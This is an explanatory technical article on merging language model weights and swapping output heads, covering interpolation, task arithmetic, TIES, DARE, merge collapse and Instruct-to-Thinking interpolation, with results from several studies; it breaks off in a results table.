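# Merging language model weights and swapping output heads: effects on reasoning and safety

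## What is combined when models are merged

Model merging makes a new language model out of existing ones without further training. It uses simple arithmetic to combine the weights of two or more models, the numbers set during training, into one set of the same size. A related practice replaces a single component of one model, such as the last matrix, with the same component from another. Developers use both methods to combine skills, shorten a model's reasoning or restore safety behaviour that later training has weakened. But the resulting model may reason worse than the original models, become less coherent, give wrong answers with too much confidence or comply with harmful requests that the originals refused.

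A checkpoint is a saved copy of all of a model's weights, and a parent model is any checkpoint used in a merge.

### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models have the same sequence of parts. The first is a token table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. A token's row becomes the starting hidden state at its position, a vector that each layer then updates. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Both add their output to the hidden state. After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the hidden state, and a final matrix called the output head turns it into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model converts the logits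 into probabilities for the next token.

The tutorial *Merge LLMs with mergekit* includes a log of a merge of descendants of Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion weights. The merge processes 291 separate blocks of numbers. The 32 layers account for 288 of them, since each layer has four attention matrices, three feed-forward matrices and two short normalisation vectors. The other three are the token table, the final normalisation and the output head. The table and the head each measure 32,000 by 4,096, with one row per token and one column per component of the hidden state, so each has about 131 million weights, a little under 2% of the model.

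### One ancestor, many descendants

Most language model developers start from a checkpoint that someone else has published and fine-tune it, continuing its training on a smaller and narrower set of examples, such as medical questions or conversations. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the values of the weights but not their number or arrangement. Two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, called their common ancestor, therefore have matrices of identical shape, and each weight in one model has a counterpart in the other.

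Such families can be large. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces the family trees of the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. One of these trees has an IBM model at its root and 146 derivatives. A merged model has more than one parent, so a family that includes merges is not a tree. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning is the most common kind of derivation, with 21% of downloads.

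Fine-tuning also changes the weights very little. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that a fine-tuned model's weights usually differ from its ancestor's by at most 0.002. Continued pretraining, meaning further training on large amounts of general text, increased the differences to around 0.03.

Many models cannot be merged with each other because their weights differ in shape. Faroz (2026), in *MeRoTune*, looked for pairs of full fine-tunes of one checkpoint with the same architecture, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and vocabulary. A Russian model did not qualify because its makers had replaced the tokenizer, which left it with 145,152 vocabulary entries instead of its ancestor's 151,936. Even when the shapes match, merging can still cause merging collapse, a severe loss of ability in a merged model whose parents each work well.

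Merging is attractive mostly because it takes few resources. Arcee's *mergekit*, a widely used open-source merging program, needs no training run and no access to the parents' training data, and it can work on an ordinary processor or on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. The Mistral merge in the log took four minutes and 22 seconds. Running several models side by side and pooling their answers would also combine their strengths, but each query would take as much computation as all the models together, while a merged model takes only as much as one.

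Merging formulas don't use data, but developers often need data to apply them well. Most formulas contain a merge coefficient, λ, which sets how much each parent contributes, and the developer has to choose its value. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) chose theirs by scoring candidates on held-out examples. A developer who wants a good merge needs test questions for every ability the model is supposed to keep.

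### The formulas, followed through one weight

Take a single weight that has the value 1.0 in the common ancestor. Fine-tuning has raised it to 1.4 in parent A and lowered it to 0.9 in parent B. (Real changes are hundreds of times smaller.)

Linear interpolation is a weighted average of two checkpoints, taken weight by weight:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \lambda\,\theta_A + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_B$$

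Here θ stands for all the weights of a model. With λ = 0.5, the example gives 1.15. The method produces one model from two without reference to the ancestor, but it dilutes each parent's changes. Parent A had moved the weight by 0.4, and averaging keeps only half of that change, or a tenth if there were ten parents. B's change in the opposite direction reduces the result further.

Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, deals with a different kind of shrinkage. If two long lists of weights point in different directions, their average is shorter than either, as a point halfway along a straight tunnel lies closer to the Earth's centre than both of its ends. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe this loss of magnitude as a possible source of degraded representations. SLERP follows the arc instead of the tunnel:

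$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{\theta_A \sin(\Omega - t\,\Omega) + \theta_B \sin(t\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}$$

Ω is the angle between the two lists, and t runs from 0 (parent A) to 1 (parent B). The length stays exactly constant only if both lists have the same length.

SLERP's result depends on the angle between two sets of weights, so it needs at least a whole matrix from each model. When two matrices of equal norm are at a right angle, their average keeps only 71% of that norm, and SLERP gives a noticeably different result. At two degrees, the average loses only about 0.015%. Models descended from the same ancestor tend to have small angles between their weights. The code in FusionBench's *Merge Large Language Models using SLERP* switches to linear interpolation when the cosine of the angle exceeds 0.9995 (an angle of just under two degrees), because the SLERP formula becomes numerically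 unstable there. For nearly parallel matrices, the example weight is therefore 1.15 again.

In two studies, linear and spherical (SLERP) merges had nearly the same benchmark scores. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024), in *Arcee's MergeKit*, merged a medical model with a chat model, both descended from Llama 2 7B, and the two methods scored within half a point of each other on all six tests. These results give little support to their view that SLERP's success is a sign that the curved path between models often avoids a rise in error on the straight one. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, also got nearly the same average scores from SLERP as from a plain half-and-half average.

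Task arithmetic starts from the changes rather than from the finished models. A task vector is a fine-tuned model's weights minus the weights of its common ancestor, θ₀. The method adds the task vectors up, scales the sum and puts it back on the ancestor:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\sum_i \tau_i, \qquad \tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$$

In the example, the task vectors' entries are +0.4 and −0.1, so with λ = 1 the merged weight is 1.0 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.3. This avoids the dilution because each change can be added at full strength. With one task vector and λ = 1, the formula gives the fine-tuned model. When Ilharco and colleagues added pairs of task vectors from image classifiers, the merged models kept on average 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy. With all eight task vectors, the best merged model kept 91.2%.

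The coefficient can also be negative, which pushes the model away from a behaviour. The same team fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted the task vector from the original model's weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

Task arithmetic does not address interference. In the example, B's small downward change partly cancels A's large upward one, whether or not it affected B's performance. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) identified two sources of interference: changes that have little effect on the performance of the model they came from, and changes that move the same weight in opposite directions. TIES (for "trim, elect sign and merge") handles each source in a separate step, then averages the remaining changes.

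1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the largest changes and set the rest to zero. The default keeps the top 20%, because across eleven tasks the specialists did about as well with only those changes as with all of them.
2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the surviving changes and note whether the sum is positive or negative.
3. Merge: average only the changes that have the elected sign, multiply by λ (1 by default) and add the result to the ancestor.

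Suppose both changes in the example survive trimming. Their sum is +0.3, so TIES chooses the positive sign and discards the −0.1. The merged weight is 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4. Song and Zheng call the second step majority voting, which is misleading because the sign depends on the size of the changes, not the number of models. If a third parent had also moved the weight by −0.1, two of the three changes would be decreases, but the merged weight would still be 1.4.

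DARE ("drop and rescale") thins out task vectors at random. It sets each change to zero with probability p and divides the survivors by 1 − p:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{(1-m)\,\tau}{1-p}, \qquad m = 1 \text{ with probability } p, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

At a drop rate of one half, A's change of +0.4 becomes either 0 or 0.8. The weight ends up at 1.0 or 1.8, which average to the 1.4 that training found. This can work because each number a layer computes is a sum over many weights, so the errors largely cancel. Dropping changes is again meant to reduce interference, since two models seldom change the same weight if most entries of each task vector are zero. DARE only prepares the task vectors, and task arithmetic or TIES then combines them.

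Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of the changes, and sometimes 99%, with little loss. Without the rescaling, dropping even 30% or 40% made results noticeably worse. Their proof covers only the average output of a single linear step, not the spread around that average, which grows with the drop rate p. At p = 0.99, each surviving change is multiplied by 100. This is harmless while the changes are tiny, which fits their finding that DARE stops working on models whose weights have moved by around 0.03.

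More elaborate formulas do not reliably give better models. Yadav and colleagues merged specialists built on T5-large, an older text model, and got an average score of 59.6 from plain averaging, 73.3 from task arithmetic and 76.9 from TIES. The separate specialists averaged 88.8. In the medical merge by Goddard and colleagues, linear interpolation did best on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scoring 48.4 against 45.0 for TIES and 41.2 for DARE with TIES. This second result comes from one pair of parent models and one choice of settings. Still, it makes sense that methods that reduce interference help most when many models change the same weights, and Yadav and colleagues found that sign conflicts become more frequent as more models are merged.

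### Two meanings of "base"

Papers on merging use the word "base" for two things. One is a pretrained model, which has learned only to continue text and has had no instruction or safety training. The other is the common ancestor, the checkpoint subtracted to form task vectors. In the early experiments these were the same checkpoint, but people now often fine-tune models that have already had instruction training, and the common ancestor is then an instruction-trained model.

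The choice of ancestor changes the result because, with two parents and λ = 1, task arithmetic gives A + B − ancestor. If a developer subtracts the wrong checkpoint, the merged model's weights are off by the full difference between that checkpoint and the true ancestor. The table repeats the example with a second candidate ancestor, whose weight is 1.2.

| Method | Ancestor 1.0 | Ancestor 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
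| Average | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| TIES, λ = 1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

TIES switches from one parent's value to the other's because the changes are now +0.2 and −0.3, and the negative change is larger. The average stays the same. Wu and colleagues show that linear interpolation is task arithmetic with coefficients λ and 1 − λ, and because these add up to 1, the ancestor cancels out.

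Wu and colleagues also ran into this ambiguity when they merged two models from the Qwen3-4B family, an Instruct model trained to answer directly and a Thinking model trained to write out long reasoning first. Two older checkpoints could serve as the ancestor: the pretrained Qwen3-4B-Base and the hybrid Qwen3-4B, which can answer either way. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, task arithmetic scored 76.3 with the pretrained model as ancestor and 39.0 with the hybrid. Wu and colleagues conclude that the hybrid is the worse choice, but on the same test their TIES merge scored higher with the hybrid (66.5) than with the pretrained model (57.0). Comparing the weights doesn't show which checkpoint is the true ancestor either. By their measure of distance, the Thinking model is very slightly closer to the hybrid (0.0633 against 0.0638), and the Instruct model is slightly closer to the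 pretrained model (0.0562 against 0.0589).

The term "base model" has other meanings in software. On Hugging Face, the "base_model" tag identifies a model's direct predecessor, and *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) reconstructs lineages from these tags. In mergekit, the "base_model" setting for SLERP is just one of the two parents.

### Replacing a part is also a merge

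None of the formulas requires the same coefficient everywhere. Linear interpolation can have a separate one for each part p of the model:

$$\theta^{(p)}_{\text{merged}} = \lambda_p\,\theta^{(p)}_A + (1-\lambda_p)\,\theta^{(p)}_B$$

Setting every λ to 0.5 gives the plain average. Setting λ to 1 for the output head and 0 for everything else gives model B with A's head. Averaging whole models and swapping components are therefore special cases of the same operation, and a swap is a merge whose coefficients are all 0 or 1.

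Merging tools can already treat parts of a model differently. Arcee's program accepts different coefficients for different layers and for attention and feed-forward matrices, and its "passthrough" method copies blocks from a single model unchanged. Wu and colleagues tested mixed settings, with λ = 0.8 in 12 or 24 of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B and λ = 0 in the others. Before averaging, Faroz applies a learned correction to the attention matrices for queries and keys, which determine how strongly one position attends to another. All other weights are interpolated in the ordinary way. TIES makes a similar choice for each weight. Where two parents disagree in sign and λ is 1, the merged weight is a copy of one parent's, like the 1.4 in the example. In the lecture *Model Merging & Patching*, Shenaj (2026) distinguishes merging, which typically changes all the weights, from patching, which makes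 a local change to one model. Transplanting an output head falls between the two because it is a local change that uses weights from a second model.

The shared formula describes the arithmetic but does not predict how the resulting model will behave. When λ is 1 everywhere, the result is parent A unchanged. When λ is 1 for the head and 0 elsewhere, A's head receives hidden states from B's layers, and the two were never trained together. A whole-model average is also untrained, but averaging changes all the parts together. Measurements on whole-model merges are therefore only indirect evidence about swapped heads.

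Two kinds of model fit the scheme badly. In models with tied embeddings, the output head and the token table are the same matrix. Unless the developer first stores them separately, they share one coefficient, and replacing the head also replaces the token table. The second kind is made by stacking layers from several models, as in Goliath-120b, a well-known example that Goddard and colleagues mention. The stacked model has more layers than its parents, so its weights no longer have counterparts to average with.

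## When averaged weights still work and when they collapse

The average of two checkpoints is a set of weights that no training run produced, so it may not work as a language model. Researchers check by measuring the loss, which is low when a model predicts text well. The loss is usually the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. When the loss rises by 1, the probability the model gives to the correct tokens falls by a factor of about 2.7.

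### Low loss between relatives

Two checkpoints are linearly mode connected if the loss stays low everywhere on the straight line between them. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, measure departures from this with the loss barrier. It is the largest gap between the loss of an interpolated model and the matching average of its parents' losses:

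$$B = \max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\lambda\theta_A+(1-\lambda)\theta_B\big)-\big(\lambda\mathcal{L}(\theta_A)+(1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big)\Big]$$

With a barrier near zero, every linear interpolation predicts about as well as its parents do.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, devised a test for when this happens. They trained two copies of one network with different random noise, such as a different order of examples, and measured the error along the straight line between the two sets of trained weights. If the error rose by less than 2%, they counted the copies as connected. The two copies can also start from a checkpoint partway through training. According to the overview *Model Merging* (2026), standard image-recognition networks pass the test when the copies start from an early checkpoint or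 any later one, and later runs from that early checkpoint all end in the same connected region.

Fine-tuning starts long after that point, which is the usual explanation for why averaging works between relatives. Song and Zheng also give a limit on how bad the midpoint can be:

$$\mathcal{L}\Big(\tfrac{\theta_A+\theta_B}{2}\Big)-\tfrac12\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_A)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big)\le\frac{\beta}{8}\,\lVert\theta_A-\theta_B\rVert^2$$

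Here β is an upper limit on how sharply the loss curves, and the last factor is the squared distance between the parents. Doubling that distance quadruples the limit on how much the loss can rise at the midpoint, though the actual rise may be much smaller or zero.

### The same function with its units in another order

Two models trained from different random starting weights usually have a high loss barrier between them, even if both perform well. One reason is that many different sets of weights can represent the same function.

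A feed-forward layer might have one input, two units and one output. Each unit multiplies the input x by an incoming weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and then multiplies by an outgoing weight. The layer adds the two results. If the incoming weights are 1 and −1 and both outgoing weights are 1, the output is the absolute value of x. A second model might have the same two units in the opposite order, with incoming weights −1 and 1, and compute the same function. But averaging the two models gives incoming weights of 0 and 0, so the merged layer outputs zero for every input.

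According to Song and Zheng, a network with L hidden layers of n units each has (n!)^L equivalent orderings of its units. For the six feed-forward layers of the small GPT-2 models that Theus and colleagues trained, with 2,048 units per layer, that number has more than 35,000 digits. Two independent training runs will therefore almost certainly produce different orderings. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because each unit already has a role when fine-tuning starts, and small changes to the weights don't reorder the units.

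Besides reordering units, there are other ways to change a language model's weights without changing its outputs. All layers read from and write to the same hidden state. Rotating the coordinates of that vector and adjusting every matrix that reads or writes it, including the token table and the output head, leaves the model computing the same function. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) lists several more. The attention heads, which are parallel units within an attention part, can swap places. Inside each head, a change to the key matrix can cancel a change to the query matrix, and the same holds for the value and output matrices.

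### What alignment achieves

These changes don't affect a model's behaviour, so a developer can apply them to one model until its weights correspond to the other's, and then average the two. Verma and Elbayad (*Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, 2024) tried this on five BERT models, each trained from a different random start. BERT is an older model that fills in missing words. They ran pairs of models on the same 100,000 sentences and matched the units whose outputs rose and fell together. They matched attention heads in the same way.

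At the midpoint, alignment cut perplexity (e raised to the loss) almost sevenfold compared with plain averaging, but the remaining barrier was 3.71, far too high for a usable model. Even after matching, the average correlation between paired units was no higher than 0.3, so many units had no close counterpart in the other model. Reordering the components of the hidden state made the results worse. Every layer has to use the same order, which leaves much less room to find a good match.

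Theus and colleagues got better results by allowing rotations of the hidden state as well as reordering. They start from an alignment that makes the two sets of weights as similar as possible, then train the alignment to lower the loss of the interpolated model, which leaves the function of each parent unchanged. Li and Shen align both models at once instead of fitting one to the other, and they also train the changes inside attention heads. The table gives the loss barriers for pairs of independently trained models.

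| Models | No alignment | Weights matched | Alignment of one model trained | Alignment of both models trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 (Theus and colleagues) | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 | – |
| Pythia-160M (Li and Shen) | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M (Li and Shen) | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B (Li and Shen) | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

For Pythia-1B, the unaligned barrier of 4.60 means that the averaged model assigns about 100 times less probability to the correct tokens. After the best alignment, the probability drops by only about a fifth. Matching the weights without training barely changed the barrier for the Pythia models, and slightly raised it for the two larger ones. When Theus and colleagues trained an alignment that could reorder the GPT-2 models' hidden states but not rotate them, the barrier was 1.58, so most of the further gain came from rotation.

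These results show that much of the apparent distance between unrelated models comes from how they store their functions, but they don't yet give developers a practical way to merge such models. The alignment needs text and a training run, which removes much of the appeal of merging. A low barrier also means only that the merged model predicts text about as well as its parents, not that it has combined their skills. Li and Shen found that the barrier stayed low for Pythia at 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo-7B, a model of similar size. They suggest that differences in training data, starting weights or optimisation may explain the gap.

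Aligning models' weights before merging adds little when the models descend from the same base. In *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs*, Horoi, Cho and colleagues (2025) worked with descendants of Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted the weights of Llama's Instruct model from those of Nemotron-Nano, a reasoning model that Nvidia built on it, and added the difference to Tulu 3, a separate instruction-trained descendant. Without alignment, Tulu 3's average on six hard reasoning benchmarks rose from 29.3 to 63.3, compared with 69.7 for Nemotron-Nano itself. Aligning Tulu 3 with the Instruct model first raised the result only to 64.4. Most of the reasoning skill therefore transferred without alignment, which suggests that the units in the two branches still had the same roles.

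### How far apart relatives can be

Song and Zheng's bound suggests that distance is the main danger. In *The Thinking Spectrum*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured the distance between the Instruct and Thinking versions of two Qwen3 models, as a percentage of the overall length of the Instruct model's weights. For comparison, they measured the same distance between the parents of two earlier merges that had worked well.

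| Pair of parents | Relative distance |
|---|---|
| NeuralBeagle14-7B and Turdus | 0.55% |
| WildMarcoroni-Variant1-7B and WestSeverus-7B-DPO-v2 | 0.64% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Instruct and Thinking | 3.78% |
| Qwen3-4B, Instruct and Thinking | 7.90% |

The 4B pair is about 14 times as far apart as the closest pair. If the loss curved equally sharply for both pairs, the ceiling on the midpoint's extra loss would be about 200 times as high. Interpolation didn't cause a collapse in either Qwen3 pair, although Lan and colleagues had expected trouble for this reason. The merged models remained usable all along the line between the parents, though their accuracy and answer length changed. The main defect was that some answers mixed the two parents' formats, for instance by including stray reasoning tags.

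Lan and colleagues propose that interpolated models resemble checkpoints from a training run that gradually turns the Instruct model into the Thinking model. This would explain why the interpolated models work, but the researchers acknowledge that Qwen's developers did not make the Thinking model this way and that the idea has no mathematical basis yet.

TIES and DARE both assume that a small share of the changes in a task vector is enough to carry the new skill, as it was in Yu and colleagues' tests. But when Lan and colleagues applied DARE to the difference between the same Instruct and Thinking models, dropping just 50% of it destroyed almost all language ability. Using the pretrained model as the ancestor gave the same result. The differences were also spread over the whole model, with a distribution close to what two sets of independent random numbers would give.

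Lan and colleagues conclude that the shift from direct answers to long reasoning is a coordinated change across the network, which a sparse sample cannot replace. This is strong evidence against treating sparsity as a general property of task vectors. But the size of the changes may also contribute to the failure. At a drop rate of one half, DARE returns half of the weights to their Instruct values and pushes the others past their Thinking values by the same amount. The result is as far from the Thinking model as the Instruct model is, but in a random direction. In the 4B pair, this distance is an error of 7.9%.

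Dropping 99% of a difference of only 0.55% would typically add an error of about 5.5%, so a smaller task vector can still work at a much higher drop rate, even if it is just as dense. The task vector's size does not explain everything, since the error for the 30B pair would be only 3.8%.

Another experiment by Lan and colleagues fits this reading. They copied the Thinking model's values into the Instruct model only for the weights that differed most between the two. They chose this method for its lack of theoretical support, and it produced working models. Copying leaves each weight at one parent's value, while DARE's rescaling moves many weights beyond both parents' values.

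### When specialists lose their skills

Models fine-tuned from the same base can still merge badly. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models, from T5-Base to Qwen2.5-14B, separately on each of eight tasks from GLUE, an older collection of short language tests. They merged each model's eight specialists into one with plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and SLERP. They measured the accuracy lost as a percentage of each specialist's score on its own task.

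With plain averaging, the mean loss ranged from 13.7% for Qwen2.5-3B to 29.0% for T5-Base. DARE did worst, losing 66.1% on Llama-3.1-8B. The losses also differed greatly between tasks, as the table shows for three tasks on Qwen2.5-7B with plain averaging.

| Task | Specialist | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a sentence positive or negative?) | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 88.0 | 63.2 |
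| WNLI (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 78.9 | 19.7 |

The larger 14B model did no better on WNLI, where its score fell from 84.5 to 12.7. On QQP, all five methods gave the 7B model the same score of 63.2. Five different formulas are unlikely to cause the same partial loss of skill, so the merged models probably gave the same answer to nearly every pair of questions.

The problem was also common among models that Cao and colleagues had not trained. They drew 64 fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B from a public collection and merged them in 25 random groups of eight. In about two thirds of the groups, performance on the worst-affected task fell by more than 30%. Only one group stayed within 10% of the original models.

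Cao and colleagues argue that collapse depends on the tasks and very little on the merging method. In their statistical test on the GLUE merges, the effect of the task was highly significant (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻³⁶) and that of the method was not significant (p = 0.575). Their claim is convincing for plain averaging, task arithmetic and SLERP, which gave similar results for most models. It is too strong for DARE, whose average loss on Llama-3.1-8B was three times that of plain averaging.

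To find out what makes tasks incompatible, Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of the Qwen2.5-3B specialists. They compared the losses with four measures of conflict between weights, including the share of weights that the two specialists had moved in opposite directions and the angle between the task vectors. None of the four was significantly related to the loss for any merging method. They also ran the specialists on the same inputs, five examples from each task, and calculated the distance between their last-layer hidden states. This distance was significantly related to the loss for every method except DARE.

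If two specialists' hidden states for an input are a distance Δ apart, no merged model's hidden state can be closer than Δ/2 to both. Cao and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of specialists, but their theorem assumes that every average of the specialists has a low training loss, which seems inconsistent with a collapsed merge.

The measure helped in one practical trial. In one Mistral group, the worst task lost 70.8%. When Cao and colleagues replaced that task with others whose hidden states were more similar to those of the rest of the group, the worst loss fell to 17.8% in one new group and 19.1% in another.

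It also missed serious losses in another group, where two tasks lost between 30% and 58%, depending on the method, despite having lower mismatch scores than a task that lost at most 16%. Among the GLUE specialists, only QQP and WNLI had clearly raised scores, so a few outlying tasks may account for much of the relationship. Hidden states are the better predictor in this study, but a good score does not guarantee that a merge will work.

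### Predicting a collapse from the weights

*Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, October 2026) found that weights can predict collapse. The study examined 22 merges from four model families and called a merge destructive if its perplexity exceeded 100 or its average on six benchmarks fell more than 10 points below the common ancestor's. Seven merges were destructive, and the other fifteen stayed within a point of the ancestor or improved on it.

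Their predictor is the variance of the task vectors. For each weight, it measures how widely the specialists' changes are spread around their average. If one specialist moved a weight by +0.4 and another by −0.1, the average is 0.15 and the variance is 0.0625. Lee and colleagues average this over the feed-forward matrices to get Ī, then calculate a score for a merge of K specialists:

$$s=\lambda\sqrt{\bar I/K}$$

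Here λ multiplies the average task vector. The formula estimates how much random disturbance the merge adds to the ancestor's weights, assuming the differences between the specialists behave like independent noise. Computing it requires no test questions and takes minutes on an ordinary processor.

A threshold of 0.0019 flagged five of the seven destructive merges and none of the harmless ones. Lee and colleagues also fixed the threshold and predicted fourteen outcomes before evaluating the merges, and twelve of the predictions were right. The two wrong predictions were for a maths model merged with a finance model, and a code model merged with its own instruction-trained version. Both merges scored far below the threshold, yet their benchmark averages fell from the ancestor's 68.1 to 37.0 and 39.3.

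All seven destructive merges came from the Qwen2.5 family, and five of them included one of its code models. Results from the other families show that the score rarely raises a false alarm, but not whether it can detect a collapse. Some of the score's predictive power also comes from the size of the changes, since the average squared size of the task vectors separated destructive from harmless merges about as well as their variance did.

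This helps reconcile the two studies. The four weight measures that failed for Cao and colleagues are all ratios or angles, which do not depend on the size of the task vectors. Lee and colleagues also found that measures of this kind failed. Harmless merges even tended to have more disagreement in sign, which casts doubt on TIES, since resolving such disagreements is one of its main steps. The two studies also define failure differently. A merged model that forgets one specialist's task but keeps its general abilities has collapsed by Cao and colleagues' measure but is harmless by Lee and colleagues' definition.

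Lee and colleagues also produced a collapse on purpose. They continued pretraining one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, the two copies still merged without harm. They then trained both for up to another billion tokens at five times the learning rate. The score crossed the threshold and the merge collapsed, as predicted, averaging 35.8 against the ancestor's 56.1, even though each copy had improved on its own kind of text, with perplexity on Japanese falling from 16.7 to 12.2.

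The repair, PRISM, averages the task vectors and then removes most of the result. It sets small changes to zero and shrinks the rest by an amount that is fixed within each layer and larger in layers where the specialist models differ more. The table shows a merge of Qwen2.5-7B's maths and code models.

| Model | Average on six benchmarks | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| Common ancestor | 68.0 | 62.8 |
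| Task arithmetic | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| Average shrunk evenly to PRISM's size | 68.1 | 62.2 |
| PRISM | 67.8 | 65.9 |

PRISM kept about 0.1% of the changes, and the resulting update was only 2.2% as long as the plain average. Shrinking the whole average to that length avoided the collapse just as well. PRISM therefore works mainly by returning the model almost to its ancestor, and the changes it keeps add a small gain in programming. The merged model loses much of what the specialists had learned. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it scored 30.2, compared with 53.6 for the maths model. PRISM also did nothing for the two collapses that the score had missed, because it does not shrink the update when few of the changes cancel each other. Lee and colleagues did not test safety behaviour, and they warn that removing changes could weaken it.

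### Merging whatever is available

Developers often have a collection of public fine-tunes with overlapping purposes. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested merges of such collections in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. They used four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion weights. For each model, they merged random selections of two to ten from a set of twelve public fine-tunes, as well as all twelve together. They compared six merging methods on sixteen general benchmarks.

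Task arithmetic, the oldest of the six methods, gave the clearest gains. It beat the common ancestor in 49% of two-model merges, 88% of four-model merges and every merge of six or more. The gains were small, reaching an average of 1.02 points when all twelve models were merged. TIES and Model Stock, which pulls the average back towards the ancestor, also beat the ancestor in most larger merges, but by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on average. Only a quarter of the individual fine-tunes beat the ancestor, and on average they scored 1.11 points lower. Merging therefore got something useful out of models that had mostly lost general ability on their own.

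Hitit and colleagues also report that task arithmetic beat the best parent for three of the four models. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, where even the merge of all twelve fine-tunes fell 0.58 points short. However, for every model, the paper's own figures show that between two and nine of the twelve fine-tunes scored higher than the one listed as best. For Qwen3 4B, the listed best scored 54.5, but a quarter of the fine-tunes beat the ancestor's score of 55.3. This discrepancy weakens the evidence that merging beat every parent for the other three models, but it does not affect the reported gain over the ancestor.

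The methods that moved the weights furthest did worst. Iso-C and TSV-Merge break each layer's changes down into separate directions and rebalance them. Their merged models were often 100 to 300 away from the ancestor for the 3B and 4B models, and more than 300 away for the two 8B models. The other methods generally stayed below 50. With all twelve fine-tunes merged, Iso-C scored an average of 5.36 points below the ancestor and TSV-Merge 2.36 points below. Hitit and colleagues think that these methods push the model out of the connected region around its ancestor, while task arithmetic stays close to the ancestor.

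## Interpolating between an Instruct and a Thinking model

A Thinking model does better than an Instruct model on hard problems, but it writes thousands of tokens before it answers, which takes time and money. On easy questions, much of that writing is unnecessary. Merging the two kinds of model, which researchers call long-to-short merging, can shorten the reasoning without further training.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used the method for Kimi k1.5 in early 2025, averaging the weights of a long-reasoning model and a short-answer model (linear interpolation at λ = 0.5). *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) reports that the merged model used tokens more efficiently than the long-reasoning one and lost very little accuracy.

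An average of two models' weights is one point on the line between them. Wu and colleagues tested models along the whole line for Qwen3-4B, from the Instruct model at λ = 0 to the Thinking model at λ = 1.

### Three stages

Wu and colleagues used three tests. AIME 2025 has 30 competition math problems, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions written by experts. IFEval checks whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit or a required format. The researchers sampled 64 answers to each AIME problem and eight to each question in the other two tests.

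If c of the k answers to a question are correct, two scores follow for a test of N questions:

$$\text{Mean@}k=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{k},\qquad \text{Pass@}k=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[c_i\ge 1]$$

Mean@k is the accuracy to expect from a single attempt. Pass@k is the share of questions that the model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. For example, a model with a 10% chance of answering each question correctly on any attempt would have a Mean@64 of about 10% and a Pass@64 of almost 100%.

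The third measure is the thinking ratio, the percentage of answers that contain the marker that ends a Thinking model's reasoning. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, with the thinking ratio as a range across the three tests.

| λ | AIME Mean@64 | AIME Pass@64 | AIME tokens | IFEval Mean@8 | IFEval tokens | GPQA Mean@8 | GPQA tokens | Thinking ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Instruct) | 46.6 | 76.7 | 15,097 | 83.5 | 1,174 | 41.3 | 570 | 0% |
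| 0.2 | 52.2 | 86.7 | 16,794 | 79.7 | 4,933 | 48.9 | 1,107 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 55.8 | 90.0 | 12,448 | 70.2 | 6,492 | 61.3 | 5,634 | 1–4% |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 90.0 | 11,189 | 68.8 | 2,932 | 64.5 | 7,548 | 60–70% |
| 0.6 | 71.0 | 90.0 | 12,681 | 85.9 | 1,445 | 66.2 | 8,769 | about 100% |
| 0.8 | 80.5 | 93.3 | 17,574 | 86.9 | 1,556 | 66.2 | 8,427 | about 100% |
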